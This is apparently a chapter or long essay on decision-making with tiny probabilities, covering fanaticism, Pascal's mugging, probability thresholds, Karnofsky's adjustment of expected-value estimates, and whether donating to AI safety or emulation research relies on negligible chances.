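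A limit on how good the world as a whole can be can also make distant events matter in strange ways. Lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would achieve very little if enough wonderful lives had already existed in remote galaxies. A limit doesn't rule out long shots either. Beckstead and Thomas describe a near-perfect society whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was terrible. Someone there might have to choose a small benefit for a few people that arrives only if the theory is true over a similar benefit for everyone alive, because an extra benefit counts for much more in a worse world.

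The woman could reject transitivity and say that each ticket is better than the one before it, yet the first is better than the final one. The devil could then charge her a small fee for every trade, charge her another to return the original ticket, and start again. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to accept this answer, though they think their paradox is a fair reason to take it more seriously.

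### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson (2022, *In Defense of Fanaticism*) thinks fanaticism is the most plausible of these positions. In his main example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson admits that it feels wrong to let someone die for a chance of, say, 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>.

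In *Summary*, a short account of the argument, Harris replaces the positronium with computer simulations of brains. The project resembles emulation, except that Harris stipulates that it is probably physically impossible. Nobody has shown anything similar about emulation, which is difficult because of measurement, cost and time.

Wilkinson replies that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, people refused to pay anything to insure against a 1 per cent chance of catastrophic loss. These results are good reasons not to ignore risks of 1 per cent, but they don't show that it is wrong to ignore a chance of 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>.

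His case for fanaticism begins with a chain of trades like the devil's, an argument he credits to Beckstead. He concedes that a critic could reject one of the steps, so he relies more on what else the critic would have to accept. Anyone who denies fanaticism, he argues, must sometimes accept that remote events she can't affect, even ones in ancient Egypt, change which of two options is better. She must also often refuse to rank options the way she already knows she would rank them if she learned more.

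Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, found that the general principles behind these arguments are inconsistent with fanaticism, although narrower versions support it. A fanatic therefore can't use these principles to show that only her opponents have strange views.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, would treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake, which would let us ignore Pascal's mugger. Part of Monton's case is that people live only once. Maximising expected value works well on average over a long series of bets, but nobody lives long enough to expect to win a bet with a minute chance of success.

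Wilkinson finds this reasonable when someone's own life is at stake, but less so for moral decisions, because countless people make them and the gains and losses can average out. When the chances are very small, though, averaging out would take an enormous number of decisions. If ten billion people each made a bet every second for ten billion years, they would make about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> bets, and they would almost certainly never win if each bet had a 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> chance. Averaging therefore supports fanaticism only if the universe is vastly larger, perhaps infinite, which Wilkinson thinks plausible.

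The main difficulty with Monton's proposal is where to draw the line, because any exact threshold produces odd comparisons. A chance of creating 10<sup>80</sup> good lives would count for less than a chance of creating one if the first chance were just below the threshold and the second just above it. According to *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022), someone who excludes unlikely possibilities also becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one with the same small chance.

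With a threshold, decisions also depend on how finely someone divides up the possibilities. An American driver has roughly a one in a million chance of dying for every 500 miles of driving. If she ignores chances below one in 100 million, she has no reason to wear a seat belt for any particular mile, and she could drive all 500 miles unbelted, one mile at a time. Over a lifetime, the risk of dying in a crash is about 1 in 100.

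A related problem arises when decisions come in stages. Suppose someone ignores chances below 1 in 1,000. Tomorrow she has a 10 per cent chance of being allowed to choose between £100 and a 0.5 per cent chance of £10 million. If she gets the choice, she will take the gamble, since 0.5 per cent is above her threshold and the gamble has an expected value of £50,000. Today her overall chance of winning the £10 million is 0.05 per cent, so she ignores it and would pay £1 to commit herself to the £100. Tomorrow, if she gets the choice, she will pay again to undo the commitment. The philosopher Petra Kosonen has studied such "money pumps" and regards one of them as a difficult challenge for people who ignore small probabilities.

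The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* (2025) tries to repair the proposal. Its author would add up repeated risks before applying the threshold, so that the driver considers a lifetime of journeys. He would also combine unlikely outcomes of similar size, and gradually reduce the weight of probabilities as they approach the threshold. This works well for seat belts, but the author admits that it fails for a gamble with two million equally likely prizes, each a hundred times larger than the one before, because no two are similar enough to combine and each is too unlikely to count. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that proposals to ignore small probabilities lead either back to fanatical verdicts or to circular preferences.

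Every known version of Monton's rule has serious problems, but so does fanaticism. People also disagree about what counts as a mugging; *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* (2025) considers several definitions, including one that counts only cases with infinite stakes. A vague threshold might be good enough in practice. Few people would ignore a 1 per cent chance of a disaster or pay a mugger at odds of 1 in 10<sup>16</sup>, and they can agree on both without deciding exactly what to do about the probabilities in between.

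### Karnofsky's adjustment

So far, the probabilities and prizes have been given, but in practice someone has to estimate them, and the largest estimates are often the least reliable. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own expected-value calculations.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had turned this worry into a method in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011). A donor should begin with a prior, meaning what she would expect of a project before seeing an estimate for it, and move towards the estimate only as far as its reliability justifies. Suppose her prior is a bell curve centred on 0 with a spread (standard deviation) of 1, and the errors in the estimate also follow a bell curve. Bayes' rule then gives:

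adjusted value = estimate / (1 + error²)

An estimate of 2 with an error of 1 becomes 2/(1 + 1) = 1. An estimate of 100 with an error of 50 becomes 100/(1 + 2,500), or about 0.04. The error is half the estimate in both cases, but the second project's adjusted estimate is 25 times lower than the first's, even though its original estimate was 50 times higher.

| Estimate | Error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
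| 1 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.004 |

If the error is always half the estimate, the adjusted value peaks at an estimate of 2 and then falls towards zero. A mugger who makes a wilder promise therefore becomes less persuasive. The donor doesn't have to ignore small probabilities or limit the value of anything to get this result.

But the result depends heavily on the shape of the prior. A bell curve with a spread of 1 makes a true value of 100 practically impossible, so hardly any evidence could persuade the donor that a project was that good. Some projects are a hundred times better than typical ones, and a prior based on ratios would allow for this. Suppose she expects most projects to be within a factor of ten of the typical one, and her estimate for one project is 100 times the typical value but may also be wrong by a factor of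 ten. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the estimate is 2 with an error of 1, so it shrinks to 1, and her best guess is that the project is ten times better than typical. She should be more sceptical of the estimate but still choose the project.

Karnofsky's adjustment seems right in principle for the emulation estimate, which multiplies several rough guesses. How far to reduce the estimate depends on what a donor thinks research grants usually achieve, and reasonable donors will disagree about that.

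### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Allowing for error can also make a small probability larger. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010) showed this in *Probing the Improbable*, using fears that the Large Hadron Collider might destroy the Earth. If A means that the argument behind a risk estimate is sound, then the probability of a disaster X is:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

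Suppose a physicist calculates that an experiment has a 1 in a billion chance of causing a disaster. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that her argument contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds a risk of 1 in a million, which is a thousand times larger than the figure she calculated. Because almost all of the total risk comes from the possibility that she made a mistake, having other people check the calculation would matter more than refining it.

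The same formula applies to arguments that AGI is impossible. Someone might be 90 per cent sure that van Rooij and colleagues have proved that learning human-like cognition is intractable, and that this rules out AGI. If she would otherwise give AGI a 50 per cent chance this century, she should still give it 5 per cent. To lower that to one in a million, she would have to be almost perfectly certain of the proof and its relevance, and Guerzhoy's criticisms make such certainty hard to justify.

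The possibility of model error gives much less support to the claim that a particular project will help. The collider calculation puts the risk at almost zero, so if it is wrong, the risk can only be higher. If a calculation about emulation research is wrong, the research might prevent a catastrophe, or it might cause one by speeding up AI. When these two errors are equally likely and equally serious, they cancel out, and the chance of a mistake gives a donor no reason to fund a project that she calculated to be useless.

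### Does concern about AI rest on tiny probabilities?

Critics sometimes call the case for working on AI risk a Pascal's mugging. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* replies that high stakes don't make an argument a mugging unless the probability is also very small. To judge whether the probability is that small, we have to separate the chance that a route to AGI succeeds, the chance that the result is extremely good or bad, and the chance that one person's effort changes the result.

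In AI Impacts's 2023 survey, researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. AI experts and superforecasters in a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* cites an estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill that spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce the risk by around 1 in 100,000, a figure they consider conservative.

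| Question | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Will AGI exist before 2100? | 80% | Forecasting Research Institute, median expert |
| Will emulation be the first route to succeed? | 1.3% | Metaculus |
| Will AI cause extinction or similar disempowerment? | 5% | AI Impacts, median researcher |
| Will AI cause extinction by 2100? | 3% | 2022 tournament, median AI expert |
| The same | 0.38% | 2022 tournament, median superforecaster |
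| Would $1 billion of AI safety work prevent a catastrophe? | 1 in 100,000 | Greaves and MacAskill |
| Would $100 million of emulation research prevent one? | 3 in a million | Emulation memo |
| Would $4,000 of AI safety work prevent one? | 4 in 100 billion | Greaves and MacAskill's rate, scaled down |

The first two probabilities are not tiny, unlike the chance that one donor makes the difference. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is far higher than any risk people would agree to ignore in aircraft or power stations. The experts' and superforecasters' estimates differed eightfold and are now four years old, but neither group treated extinction from AI as a one-in-a-billion event.

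The forum's entry compares this with voting. A single vote almost never decides an election, but few people think that makes voting a mugging. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* similarly argues that people should judge a $10 donation as part of humanity's whole effort to reduce the risk. One commenter disagreed, arguing that a driver who skips her seat belt today may skip it tomorrow for the same reason, so it makes sense for her to add up her own risks. But she has very little influence over what everyone else spends on AI, so it is less clear why their efforts should count towards hers.

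The commenter is right that a donor controls only her own money, but considering everyone's combined effort helps distinguish an ordinary small contribution from a mugging. Millions of votes together certainly decide an election, and if the estimates in the table are roughly right, a large effort on AI safety has a noticeable chance of preventing a disaster. People would almost certainly get nothing from the mugger even if they all paid him.

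By this test, emulation research looks like a worse way to prevent an AI catastrophe than AI safety work in general. On the memo's figures, raising the budget from $100 million to $1 billion increases the chance of success only from 3 in a million to 5 in a million. The estimate may be too pessimistic, but anyone who accepts it is relying on a tiny probability, no matter how many people join in.

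Kosonen argues that ignoring tiny probabilities would not undermine the case for giving priority to the far future, according to a summary of her *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* reaches nearly the same conclusion, because 1 in 100,000 seems too high a chance to ignore. But its author would still reject some gambles that expected-value reasoning favors. If the future might contain 10<sup>24</sup> people, a researcher with a 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> chance of preventing extinction saves 10,000 lives in expectation, yet the author would happily ignore him and buy malaria nets. Dylan Balfour's dialogue *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* also exploits the way tiny chances of huge payoffs can dominate an expected-value calculation. The mugger asks for a pint of beer and appeals to plausible facts about humanity's long future and the minute chance that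 everyday actions affect it, rather than to magic.

### How large are the stakes?

A donor may care more about the size of the stakes than about any of these probabilities. At Greaves and MacAskill's rate, $1 billion of AI safety work would in expectation save 80,000 of the eight billion people now alive, or one for every $12,500. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* assumes that malaria nets save a life for about $4,000, so nets save about three times as many lives per dollar if only people now alive count. If extinction would prevent 10<sup>14</sup> future lives, AI safety work saves one life per dollar in expectation. With Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10<sup>24</sup>, it saves ten billion.

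The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) thinks such estimates of the stakes are far too high. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, he points out that a person who survives this century's dangers still faces those of the next, and so do her descendants. Suppose each century is worth v, and humanity has the same chance r of dying out in every century. The expected value of the future is then:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

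If every century has value v and the same extinction risk r, lowering this century's risk by a small amount d adds dv/r to the expected value of the future. Even removing this century's risk entirely (d = r) adds only v, the value of one century. People who worry most about extinction often think r is high, but the higher it is, the less a given reduction adds, because something else will probably destroy humanity soon afterwards.

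With 10 billion lives per century and a risk of 20 per cent, a reduction of 1 in 100,000 is worth 10<sup>−5</sup> × 10<sup>10</sup> / 0.2 = 500,000 lives. The $1 billion programme then saves a life for about $2,000, which is only twice as cost-effective as malaria nets. A modest error in the 1 in 100,000 figure could make the nets more cost-effective.

Defenders of work on extinction risk usually reply that the danger will eventually fall. Ord and others think humanity may be in a "time of perils", a few dangerous centuries between acquiring the power to destroy itself and learning to control that power. If this century is dangerous but the risk then falls to one in a million per century, humanity can expect to last about a million more centuries if it survives this one, which would mean about 10<sup>16</sup> more lives. Reducing this century's risk by 1 in 100,000 would then be worth about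 100 billion lives.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far, so soon and for so long. Some people expect well-designed superintelligent AI to reduce it, for example by preventing wars and pandemics. That is possible, but the claim that AI would remove nearly every danger for a million centuries is much stronger than the claim that AI is dangerous now. It needs its own evidence.

Others, including Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reply that governments don't need to count future generations. American regulators regularly accept costs of several million dollars per life saved, so $12,500 is cheap by their standards. This reply avoids Thorstad's criticism of the long-term stakes, but it doesn't give donors a reason to prefer preventing catastrophes to buying malaria nets.

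For that donor, the time of perils may matter even if she thinks it unlikely. If she gives it a 1 per cent chance, it adds a billion lives to the programme's expected value, 2,000 times the 500,000 from the constant-risk calculation. She would have to lower the chance to about 5 in a million before the two contributed equally. But the chance that her $1 billion prevents extinction and the safe future then follows is 1 per cent of 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 10 million. If she ignores everything below one in a million, her answer depends on whether she applies that rule to her own money or to everyone's efforts together.
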